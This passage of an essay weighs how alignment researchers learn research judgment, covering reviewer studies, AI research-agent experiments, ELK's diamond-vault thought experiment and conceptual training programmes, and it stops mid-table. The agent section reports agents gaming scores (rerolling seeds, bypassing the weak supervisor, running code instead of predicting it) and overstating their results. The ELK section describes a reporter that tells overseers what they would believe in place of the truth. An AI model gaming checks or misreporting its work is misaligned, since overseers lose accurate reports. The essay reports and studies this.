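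The causes of disagreement matter more for teaching than how often reviewers disagree. Baig and colleagues had a model classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 32% of them, a reviewer had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or both reviewers found the text confusing. More time would fix many of these. In another 23%, the reviewers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. People can learn about such facts from experiments, including small ones.

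A further 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. A mentor can teach a learner to weigh them as the mentor does, but an equally experienced mentor might teach a different weighting. Reviewers' preferences also may not have mainly reflected importance. When five models compared the proposals on each quality, the reviewers' choices correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the models' ratings of novelty, but only 0.07 to 0.23 with the models' ratings of importance. The models may have misjudged importance, though, since most of them did badly on the main test.

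The study included no beginners, so it can't show that experience improves judgment. It is also hard to replace opinions with a better measure of success. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, uses how quickly papers gain citations, but its developers suspect this is a flawed substitute.

### From better experiments to better problems

A small project gives plenty of practice at choosing the next experiment. In a week, someone might run ten experiments and see within a day whether each one distinguished between two explanations. It takes longer to learn whether these were the best ten to run, but a review at the end of the week will show some that were clearly a waste of time. Small projects can also teach people to spot confounds (other differences that could explain a result), especially if a colleague points out the ones they missed. But the learner gets almost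 no feedback on whether the problem mattered, and may not have chosen it.

Nanda thinks that progress in one part of taste helps with the others because they draw on the same concepts and knowledge. This is plausible for the part of choosing problems that involves predicting what will work. Someone who has seen five probes fail on new data will be more suspicious of a proposed lie detector, and may avoid spending three months on it. Such experience could settle some factual disagreements between reviewers, but it would help much less in judging how much a reliable lie detector would reduce the danger from advanced AI.

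Data from applicants to the MATS programme gives slight evidence against a strong link between research taste and other research skills. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* analyses a test in which 393 applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Their scores correlated at only 0.03 with a composite rating of their research skills, technical ability and soft skills. If research and engineering experience generally improved taste, we would expect a higher correlation. However, MATS had already used the composite rating to decide who reached this stage, which tends to weaken such correlations, and one exercise may not measure taste very well.

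The test did predict which applicants mentors wanted. In random pairs of one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher taste score about 63% of the time. However, mentors seem to have known the scores, which could have influenced their rankings. Being ranked is also weak evidence of being a good researcher. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* notes that a coding test also modestly predicted mentors' rankings, but in an earlier cohort it did not predict how mentors evaluated people's work during the programme.

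Nanda's own team is a more telling case, since its members were very good at designing experiments and still spent much of a year improving sparse autoencoders by a measure that turned out to be a poor guide. Nanda also warns that taste often translates poorly from other fields, which suggests that it is only partly general. Better experimental judgment probably helps researchers choose feasible problems within the same area, but there is little evidence that it helps them much in choosing important ones.

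A learner who wants to practise that has to add it to the project. Before starting, they could write down what a safety team would do differently depending on the result. If they can't think of anything, they have learned something about the problem without running an experiment. They could then show their answer to two researchers with different views of the field and ask each to argue against it. They will still have only opinions, but they will see which assumptions those opinions depend on, and an experiment may be able to test some of them.

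## AI research agents: engineering skill without research judgment

A learner who gets little feedback on choosing problems may hope that enough engineering practice will develop good judgment. AI agents are an unusual test of that idea. A research agent is a language model that can write code, run experiments and act on the results for hours or days. Companies train agents heavily on programming and other tasks that a computer can mark. If skill at well-specified tasks led to skill at open-ended ones, the best agents should have both. Agents also change which human skills are scarce, and therefore which are worth practising.

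The analogy with human learners is loose. A model trains on far more code than anyone could read, but its parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so it carries lessons from one project to the next only through its notes. A person might do ten projects and work differently after each. This difference may be shrinking. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models were the first to improve substantially when playing a board game ten times. Still, evidence from agents can show only that it is possible to have a lot of engineering skill and much less research judgment, not that a person who practises engineering will fail to develop judgment.

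### Problems that come with a score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong one could reach 80% with ideal training. If the strong model reaches 70% after learning from the weak one, it has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

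Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, with a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored each idea. Their best method recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had more time, working 800 hours in total, compared with 140 for two people working ten hours a day for a week. But the agents also came up with and tested their own ideas, with only a vague starting suggestion for each copy.

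The best method also worked on tasks the agents had not seen, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 using the company's real training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was a single early trial, but Anthropic says the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they are given. A learner who tunes a method on one small model also risks exploiting features that other models don't share.

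In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten faults to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. They proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. Each method received a score combining three to five tests, and had to help on every test to score above zero. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

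For comparison, 28 safety researchers who had published on these faults spent up to eight hours each writing proposals. They produced 30 ideas covering seven faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the safety researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents also had many more attempts. If all the ideas were equally good on average and scores differed only by chance, the best of about 150 agent methods would beat the best of four human ideas on any one fault roughly 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven about four times in five.

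Starting the agents from a researcher's idea is a better test of whether human judgment helps. Thirty runs that began this way did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. When an idea takes half an hour to test, the starting point may not matter much. Anthropic similarly suggests that in its earlier experiment, the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste.

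Chen and colleagues also ran a trial closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on that audit, so 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

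### Problems that don't

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the main questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

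The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The researchers still gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with promising hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas, but they tested these on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never rethought the project. Nanda finds that newcomers hold on to flawed ideas for too long, and these agents did the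 same after giving up promising ones too easily.

Some of the failures are weak evidence about human learners. The agents used less than half of their running budget and broke explicit length limits, whereas most people would notice that they still had time to improve a paper their reviewers had just rejected. The grading could also have been biased, because the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team were also known for doubting that AI would soon take over AI research. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw many of the same failures.

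The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published one that they had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated these results. The 2% may understate Fable 5's ability, because Anthropic deliberately limited what the model can do in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

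Epoch's task also had a measurable result, so the lack of a score can't fully explain why agents did well in some experiments and badly in others. The agents also faced very different competition from one experiment to another.

| Experiment | What the agents had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Two researchers improving known methods for a week | 0.97 of the gap, against 0.23 |
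| Ten faults in small models | 30 ideas that researchers couldn't revise | Better on all seven faults compared |
| A new training method | A published method already known to work | 15% and 2% of its gain |
| Two unpublished questions | The standard of a leading conference | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |

The human standard is much higher in the last two rows, so the contrast between the agents' engineering and their judgment is probably less stark than the results suggest. Agents can also produce original work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes mathematical results, many with formal proofs, that OpenAI released from an internal model in October 2026. But the reviewers in Kirgis's experiment mainly objected to the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. Although the agent could run hundreds of experiments, it concluded from a few failed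 attempts that no method of a certain kind could work, which one reviewer called a "huge leap".

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the work that the company's researchers hand to agents. The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

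| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from better agents. The success rate also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

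This pattern is surprising if we expect agents to take over coding before work that relies on tacit knowledge, such as an engineer's sense that a run is going wrong. One possible reason is that runs are usually healthy, so an agent can often succeed by correctly reporting that nothing is wrong. The 25% figure shows that some engineering is still hard for agents, and that a learner shouldn't treat "coding" as one skill that is either automated or not.

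OpenAI's researchers still make most of the decisions. In a report with the same main title two months earlier, OpenAI said that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of agents' output. It also said that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. In the November interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas, according to The Rundown AI.

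### Whether coding practice is still worth it

Cost is one reason for people to do less engineering work. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. Another reason is that the rest of the research becomes the bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, note that making one part of research a hundred times faster may barely speed up the whole. Suppose a project takes 20 days, half of them spent coding. If an agent codes 100 times faster, the project still takes 10.1 days. People spend nearly all of that time choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results, so someone who is good only at coding has little left to do.

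This argument assumes that judgment will stay scarce, which is far from certain. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's own work, including planning research projects, and the leading ones scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including those two, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Models also did badly at predicting experienced reviewers' preferences in the TASTE benchmark. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found improvement on tasks that are hard to score as well as on coding. A newcomer who neglects engineering to concentrate on taste could find in a few years that agents have caught up in taste too.

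The usual reply is that people can't check work they couldn't have done themselves, and agents' work does need checking. In Anthropic's first experiment, the weak model was supposed to teach the strong one to judge answers to maths problems. One agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to pick that answer. Another agent, which had to predict whether some code was correct, ran the code instead. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent retrained the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which it described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A learner who tries random seeds until one matches the published figure is doing much the same thing.

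A person can catch such problems without being able to write the whole program quickly from memory. They need to understand what the experiment was meant to measure to see what is wrong with picking the most common answer. To discover that an agent is doing it, they may have to read the code, unless another AI system has already flagged it, as happened with the 39 cases.

Other problems are matters of interpretation. Chen and colleagues checked that their methods had not badly damaged the small models' general abilities. On a test of following instructions, the chosen method lowered the score for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each of the ten drops was within its margin of error, so every method passed the check. But drops in all ten cases suggest some real damage, even allowing for some faults sharing a starting model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check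 can only rule out a collapse. Recognizing that a method could pass and still do some damage takes some knowledge of statistics but no programming.

The reply therefore seems partly right, but too strong as usually stated. Experienced researchers found the faults in these experiments, and nobody tested whether someone who had never built a model could have found them. It seems sensible for a newcomer to code a small transformer by hand once, and to debug enough experiments to be able to tell from an agent's code what it really tests. After that, a month of looking for mistakes in agents' work is probably worth more than another month of writing code unaided.

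### Learning with an agent's help

These experiments measured what agents produced, not what their users learned, so they give only indirect evidence about whether AI assistance helps or hinders people learning research skills.

One likely benefit is faster feedback. If an agent cuts the time from an idea to a result from two days to half a day, a learner could see the outcomes of 500 decisions in a working year instead of 125. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, although its researchers also had more computing power than before. But this only counts as practice if the learner makes the decisions. Someone who asks an agent to replicate a paper and write up the result may have even less to decide than the physics students who followed fixed instructions.

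Agents may also replace conversations that newcomers used to learn from. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. Staff say agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting, so researchers presumably get answers sooner. But a colleague who has seen many failed runs may mention something the newcomer didn't know to ask about, while an agent may just fix the bug.

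A course such as ARENA could test this by randomly assigning half of its participants to write the code for a two-week project themselves. The other half could use agents, but would have to choose each experiment and predict its result themselves. Everyone would then review the same five agent-written reports, three of which would contain a planted flaw such as a leaked test set or a missing baseline. They would also debug an unfamiliar model without AI help. If the agent group found more of the flaws but did worse at debugging, that would suggest that using agents this way builds more research judgment but less debugging skill.

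## Eliciting latent knowledge and other conceptual problems: does empirical training prepare anyone?

Debugging skill and coding agents don't help much with a problem that offers no experiment to run. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a useful example because its difficulty is conceptual but its description is unusually clear. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI system to tell people what it knows when they can't check its answers. They published the problem through the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory.

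### The diamond and the camera

Suppose an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best to them. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera can look as good as one that stops a thief.

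If the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because of the picture, its calculations must represent the picture somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the same calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they know what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases they can't follow.

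But two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person watching would believe, and gives that as its answer.

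| Case | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the thief gives up | In the vault | "There" | "There" |
| Training: the thief tampers with the camera clumsily | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Training: the thief fools the person labelling the video | Gone, but labelled as there | "Gone", marked wrong | "There", marked right |
| Later use: tampering that no person could notice | Gone | "Gone" | "There" |

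Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. If every label is right, both reporters score 100%, so the labels don't distinguish between them. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 videos, the simulator still scores 100% but the translator scores 99.5%, so training favours the simulator, which is the wrong one.

Better data help less than one might expect. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video truthfully. The camera's software has 100 weaknesses, and the operator exploits one of them. A reporter that imitates a viewer who thinks of only three others will get this video wrong. A reporter that imitates a viewer who checks all 100 will get it right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. Adding sensors has a similar limit, which the Alignment Research Center illustrates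 by imagining tiny machines that replace everything in the room with copies good enough to pass almost any test.

Christiano and colleagues work on ELK by playing a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a case where it would fail. If the breaker finds even one plausible failure, however unlikely, the builder has to propose another method. They want a method that works in the worst case because they fear that one suited to today's systems could stop working soon after AI overtakes people, leaving no time to find another.

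Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an example from a contest for new proposals. A builder might reward a reporter for giving varied answers, because videos that look the same can hide different events, so a truthful reporter's answers should vary more than a human simulator's. The breaker replies that a reporter could vary its answers without being more truthful, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a world that fits the video and then describing that world.

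### What a replication would contribute

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who have done replications are better at this game, but the skills it requires give some indication. Engineering skill helps least, because a proposal needs no code, and Christiano and colleagues say they can test many methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Players need to know how training works, including that it can't distinguish between two reporters that give the same answers on all the training data. Coding a small network is one way to learn this, but a textbook would probably be enough.

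Experimental habits seem more useful. The human simulator is a confound, much like the length of the answers in the deception-detector example. Someone who always asks what else could produce a good score already has part of the breaker's skill. But an experimenter sensibly tests the most likely explanation first and may never test the strange ones, even though a breaker needs only one strange case. The experimenter can also match the answers for length and see what happens, while the breaker has to persuade people by argument.

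Research taste developed on small models could even mislead a learner. Someone who has seen a method succeed on five models has good reason to call it promising, but those successes don't matter in the game if someone else can describe a sixth model on which the method would fail.

The ELK game requires little preparation of any kind. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, entrants only had to make a single move and answer a counter-move, and ARC worried that good candidates were staying away because they overestimated the experience they needed. Entering is much easier than solving the problem. Paul Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

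### Learning from solved problems

Researchers often call alignment pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) recalls a year spent mainly among social scientists, who disagreed openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that natural scientists had better answers, yet they rarely argued about such questions. He attributed this to their shared paradigms, achievements that "for a time provide model problems and solutions".

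Scientists use these achievements as templates. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of astronomers who adapted a model of one planet's orbit to other planets, moons and comets. Each new orbit took some ingenuity, but they could see how it resembled the one they had solved. Kuhn later called such solved problems exemplars. Dallas Baptist University's *Model-Based Reasoning and Thomas Kuhn* adds that the difference between an expert and a well-read novice is largely tacit.

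If Kuhn is right, replication is good training wherever a field has achievements worth replicating, because a beginner who reproduces one learns to recognise the next problem as similar. ELK has no solution to reproduce, but the breaker can use its recognised failures as templates. One is the human simulator, a reporter that imitates people. For any new proposal, the breaker can check whether such a reporter would score just as well as an honest one.

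This lets a learner treat part of ELK as a known-answer project. They could read 20 old contest proposals, try to break each one, and compare their attempt with ARC's counterexample. With enough practice, they would probably recognise common mistakes quickly. But unlike Kuhn's astronomers, they couldn't also learn from successful solutions, because nobody can yet show them what a successful proposal looks like.

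### Whether alignment has model problems yet

Empirical alignment research does have problems that newcomers can copy, such as the modular-addition network and models that researchers train to misbehave. Some are similar to ELK. For example, Cywiński and Ryd (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. If the word was "dance", the model might mention rhythmic movement. They could recover the word from inside the model with either a sparse autoencoder or the logit lens, a method that shows which word a network's intermediate activations point towards.

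This is a good exemplar because anyone can understand the task, other people can repeat it, and the researchers, who chose the word, can mark every answer. But ELK matters most when nobody can mark the answers. A secret word is also part of ordinary vocabulary, whereas a very capable predictor might represent the world using concepts that include nothing like "diamond". Christiano and colleagues regard this mismatch as a central difficulty. A learner could become very good at finding secret words without ever encountering that difficulty.

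Whether these are the right model problems depends on what someone expects from future AI. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* warns that alignment research can be too concrete to apply to much more capable systems or too abstract to connect with real ones, and notes that people disagree about which projects have which fault. This disagreement fits Kuhn's account of early science. He admitted that his distinction between periods before and after a paradigm was "much too schematic", because each competing school in an early science already has something much like a paradigm. A newcomer who trains on one school's problems learns that school's view of the field, and may find it hard to tell which parts of that view everyone accepts.

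Alignment theorists are also borrowing model problems from other sciences. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks which large-scale measurements distinguish the phases a network passes through in training, and which conditions lead to each phase. Physicists ask similar questions about how water freezes. It is less clear whether the answers would make it easier to tell a direct translator from a human simulator.

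### Attempts to teach conceptual work

Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises*, published in early 2022, contains a few dozen questions rated from one to three stars for difficulty. Some have definite answers, such as one that asks readers to predict what happened when researchers bred insects from smaller groups to see whether the insects would restrain their own breeding. Others are open problems, such as the three-star exercise of producing a proposal for the ELK prize. Ngo had not tried to solve all the exercises and warned that the ratings might be far off.

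Even an answer key may not settle such questions. One exercise is to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what a person wants by working with them, doesn't solve alignment. A reader looked up the suggested answer, couldn't see how it was relevant, and wrote a different one. In a physics course, a teacher could usually say which answer was right.

Refine was a more ambitious attempt. Adam Shimi ran it in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI company, to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* rejected the idea that these researchers needed advanced mathematics and philosophy or a background in machine learning. It described a lack of feedback as a bigger obstacle, because newcomers usually didn't know anyone who could comment on their work.

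In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi reports that the programme scored 0 out of 5 on that goal. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, though not radically new ones, and a third was still developing theirs. Another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the last felt they needed more skills before working on alignment directly. All five said they gained more than they would have from their alternative plans, and several established researchers thought participants had come to understand the problem deeply.

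Five people are too few to show that such training fails. If each had a 10% chance of developing a radically new agenda, there would be about a 59% chance that none of them did. Shimi blamed the outcome on recruiting from a narrow community and on doing too little at the start to make participants look for holes in their models of alignment. He also came to doubt the goal, because training new people to find an approach passes the hard question on to them.

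In 2022, John Wentworth wrote in *most people start with the same few bad ideas* that newcomers seemed to take about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work. He thought that training about a dozen people at MATS over a summer had saved the typical participant roughly three of those years. He based this estimate on how good their project ideas seemed to him, so it may partly reflect how much they had come to share his views, though he tried to prevent that by giving little direct feedback on their ideas.

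*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a participant's account of a later round, describes four workshop sessions a week for six weeks, most of them about an hour long. Participants listed alignment proposals, tried to break them, and then looked for recurring failures. In another session, they tried to define the boundary of an agent mathematically. During the week on experiments, they had to train a small image classifier and analyse how its error changed around the trained parameters, but the writer and some others did not get far.

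Wentworth replied that many of the exercises needed more time, and recommended his lectures on linear algebra for the experiments. He also thought he had run one theory workshop badly. Participants were supposed to turn an intuitive claim into a mathematical conjecture, but many only defined a concept and never claimed that anything followed from it.

Wentworth concluded in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that nothing replaces years of technical study. This is consistent with his earlier optimism if a short course can help people choose better projects without teaching them the mathematics they need to make progress. But we can't tell from about 24 hours of workshops what two years of well-designed training would do. Long preparation can also take more time than it saves. Wentworth estimated in 2022 that his own five years on related problems had shortened his path in alignment by only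 three or four years, so they weren't worth spending for that reason alone.

The organisers of a month-long seminar in 2026 tried removing the pressure to produce anything. *AFFINE a retrospective* reports that the 30 participants did not believe at first that the pressure was gone, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them plainly that they were there for ambitious theory, not for experiments or anything they could finish in a month. They learned largely by explaining topics to one another, and rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10.

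The organisers say that the numbers don't matter and that they can't measure what they were aiming for. Students also liked the doctoral boot camps, which had no detectable effect on their research skills. Outsiders have nothing to score either, because the seminar requires no output. The organisers could still ask participants to break the same unfamiliar proposals before and after the month, which would take an afternoon and wouldn't require a paper.

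### Getting it right on the first attempt

One of Wentworth's exercises required no knowledge of alignment. He released a metal ball at the top of a toy track on a table, and participants had to place a cup on the floor where the ball would land, preferably on the first attempt. Suppose the track drops 30 centimetres, ends level, and leaves the ball 75 centimetres above the floor. Someone who assumes that all the energy of the drop goes into forward speed will calculate a distance of

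2√(0.30 × 0.75) ≈ 0.95 metres.

But a solid ball that rolls without slipping puts two sevenths of that energy into spinning. This cuts the distance by a factor of √(5/7), to about 0.80 metres, so the ball lands 15 centimetres short of the cup. A physicist would probably remember the spin. Someone without that training could find the error by measuring the ball's speed at the end of the track.

Raymond Arnold, who designs exercises in planning and judgment, used the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which players change the rules by pushing words around. People normally solve its levels by experimenting. Arnold asked participants to write down a complete plan before making any moves, give each step a probability, and try to solve the level on the first attempt.

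Three junior alignment researchers went first, each working alone with Arnold. They all decided that their level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, gave that assumption a probability of about 70%, and failed. Each repeated this twice with new assumptions, although one eventually lowered the estimate to 60%. If these estimates had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of all nine failing would have been about 1 in 38,000. The researchers seem to have raised their confidence in an assumption because they needed it to be true.

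A later group that included more experienced people did better. One person got the plan right the first time, and another failed but had given a suitably low chance of success. A third gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance and was surprised every time by where the mistake was. Several people in this group were already pessimistic about AI, so experience may not explain the better results.

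Arnold became good at matching confidence to accuracy in a quiz game within a couple of hours, but the skill transferred poorly to predictions about matters Arnold cared about. We would expect this from the research on far transfer.

Puzzles also lack much of what makes alignment hard. The designer guarantees that a solution exists, and the game immediately shows whether a plan works. Nothing in the level looks for weaknesses in the player's plan, whereas the vault's system searches huge numbers of plans and may find the one that best exploits a flaw in the cameras. One critic suggested practising on tasks where other people look for weaknesses, such as writing secure software or a tax code without loopholes, but Arnold thought these would take too long to be good exercises.

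This objection is a strong argument against using puzzles as the main preparation for alignment, but a weaker reason to ignore the nine failures. People who are overconfident when a clear answer exists will probably not do better when none does. Still, designers deliberately make puzzles misleading, so the size of the error may not carry over to research.

### Machine learning, physics or neither

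People who recommend starting with hands-on work argue that reasoning alone is unreliable and that deep learning has advanced mainly through experiments. The autoencoder tests at Google DeepMind support this view, because the researchers' plausible argument for autoencoders turned out to be wrong. Such experience could make a theorist more cautious about plausible arguments on any subject.

Wentworth thinks people underestimate how much they can learn without new experiments. One of his examples is debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Jury trials are similar and often reach false conclusions, which he considers a bad sign for debate. The comparison is reasonable, but unlike an experiment, it can't show how often an AI debate would mislead a judge or whether changing the rules would help.

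How much experiments matter for ELK depends on the kind of solution someone wants. If researchers trained 100 reporters and all of them were direct translators, that would be excellent news for a company choosing a method for its next model. It would not satisfy Christiano and colleagues, who want a method that works however capable the system becomes, though they expect experiments to be necessary eventually. A newcomer who mainly wants to make the next few generations of AI safer therefore has a much stronger reason to start with machine learning than one who wants the kind of solution they are looking for.

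Others worry that empirical work teaches people to rely on quick feedback, which the hardest problems don't provide. tsvibt's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025) tells newcomers to break five or ten times as many proposals as they otherwise would. tsvibt recommends starting with complete plans for safe AI, because someone who examines only one component can miss a difficulty hidden in another. The advice comes from about ten years of work on these problems, and tsvibt acknowledges giving no evidence for it.

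In the discussion below the essay, a reader asked whether ordinary technical research was necessary preparation. tsvibt had suggested to about ten people that they take a job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, but didn't know whether this had worked for any of them. It may have worked for a few people who later joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a theory group. At least some of them had jobs unrelated to AI safety. tsvibt guessed that people usually adopt the opinions of their workplace and lose the energy for independent thought.

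Wentworth's 2022 essay similarly claims that people mature more slowly when they concentrate on the technical details of one approach. He estimated that 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest training an AI to help align AI, which he considered a bad idea. By 2026, however, Anthropic had agents doing a version of this on small models with considerable success. This result doesn't solve ELK, since people still have to know whether to trust the agents. But it suggests that a mentor's list of bad ideas can go out of date, and that newcomers shouldn't simply memorise it.

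Wentworth recommends physics because he has seen physicists find ways into hard problems where others see none. He means the level of knowledge rather than the qualification, and he has only an undergraduate degree, though he studied very widely. One reviewer of the 2024 essay thought it mostly expressed a taste for physics-style research. Physicists are also a selected group, so their success may not be due to their training.

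Some people who distrust empirical training disagree with Wentworth about physics. tsvibt compares alignment to reaching the Moon with ancient Greek technology. In this analogy, most current empirical work is like drawing better sketches of the Moon, and much mathematical theory is like developing calculus, which would be needed eventually but takes a very long time. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* argues that independent researchers need to be unusually good at philosophy of science. Wentworth himself noticed in 2022 that philosophers tended to make unusually fast progress.

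ELK suggests that mathematics, philosophy and machine learning each prepare people for part of the work. Mathematicians are used to abandoning a general claim because of one counterexample, and one counterexample is all the breaker needs to defeat a proposal. Philosophers have more practice asking what it means for a model to "know" something. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of this, and don't expect one until someone solves the problem. Someone from machine learning is more likely to notice when a proposal assumes something false about training. The graduate-school studies also found that people improved at the kinds of reasoning they practised in their field.

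No one has compared newcomers from these backgrounds on the same conceptual problems, so a person choosing what to study has little evidence beyond their own attempts. Attempting ELK takes fairly little effort. Someone could spend five hours a week for two months looking for flaws in old proposals while continuing with small experiments, and record why they missed each flaw they didn't find. If they usually misunderstood how training works, they should build more models. If they couldn't follow the mathematics, another replication is unlikely to help.

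## Whether easy problems teach people to avoid hard ones

Someone who spends two months on ELK may learn a lot but produce nothing they can show, while a small replication nearly always yields a plot or a blog post. In December 2024, John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that this difference has shaped the whole field. He begins with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers show this streetlight effect, searching where it is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be, and he uses invented newcomers to explain why.

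### Alice, Bob and Carol

Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees and have funding for a few months. Alice works on ELK. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate, produces small but tangible results, and feels he is making progress. He carries on, and his funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, but it is very hard to measure whether they improve humanity's chances.

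Wentworth thinks something similar happens to ideas inside AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI also needs a safety strategy, and will tend to adopt whichever safety thinker's views are easiest to reconcile with racing.

Carol also starts on ELK. She notices that tampering with the sensors could make a problem impossible to detect, and wonders whether any method could work without accurate sensors. She can't see where to start, and within seconds she turns back to something easier. She comes up with reasons for this afterwards. The table lists the reasons Wentworth gives and adds what would make each one a good reason.

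| What Carol tells herself | What would make it a good reason |
|---|---|
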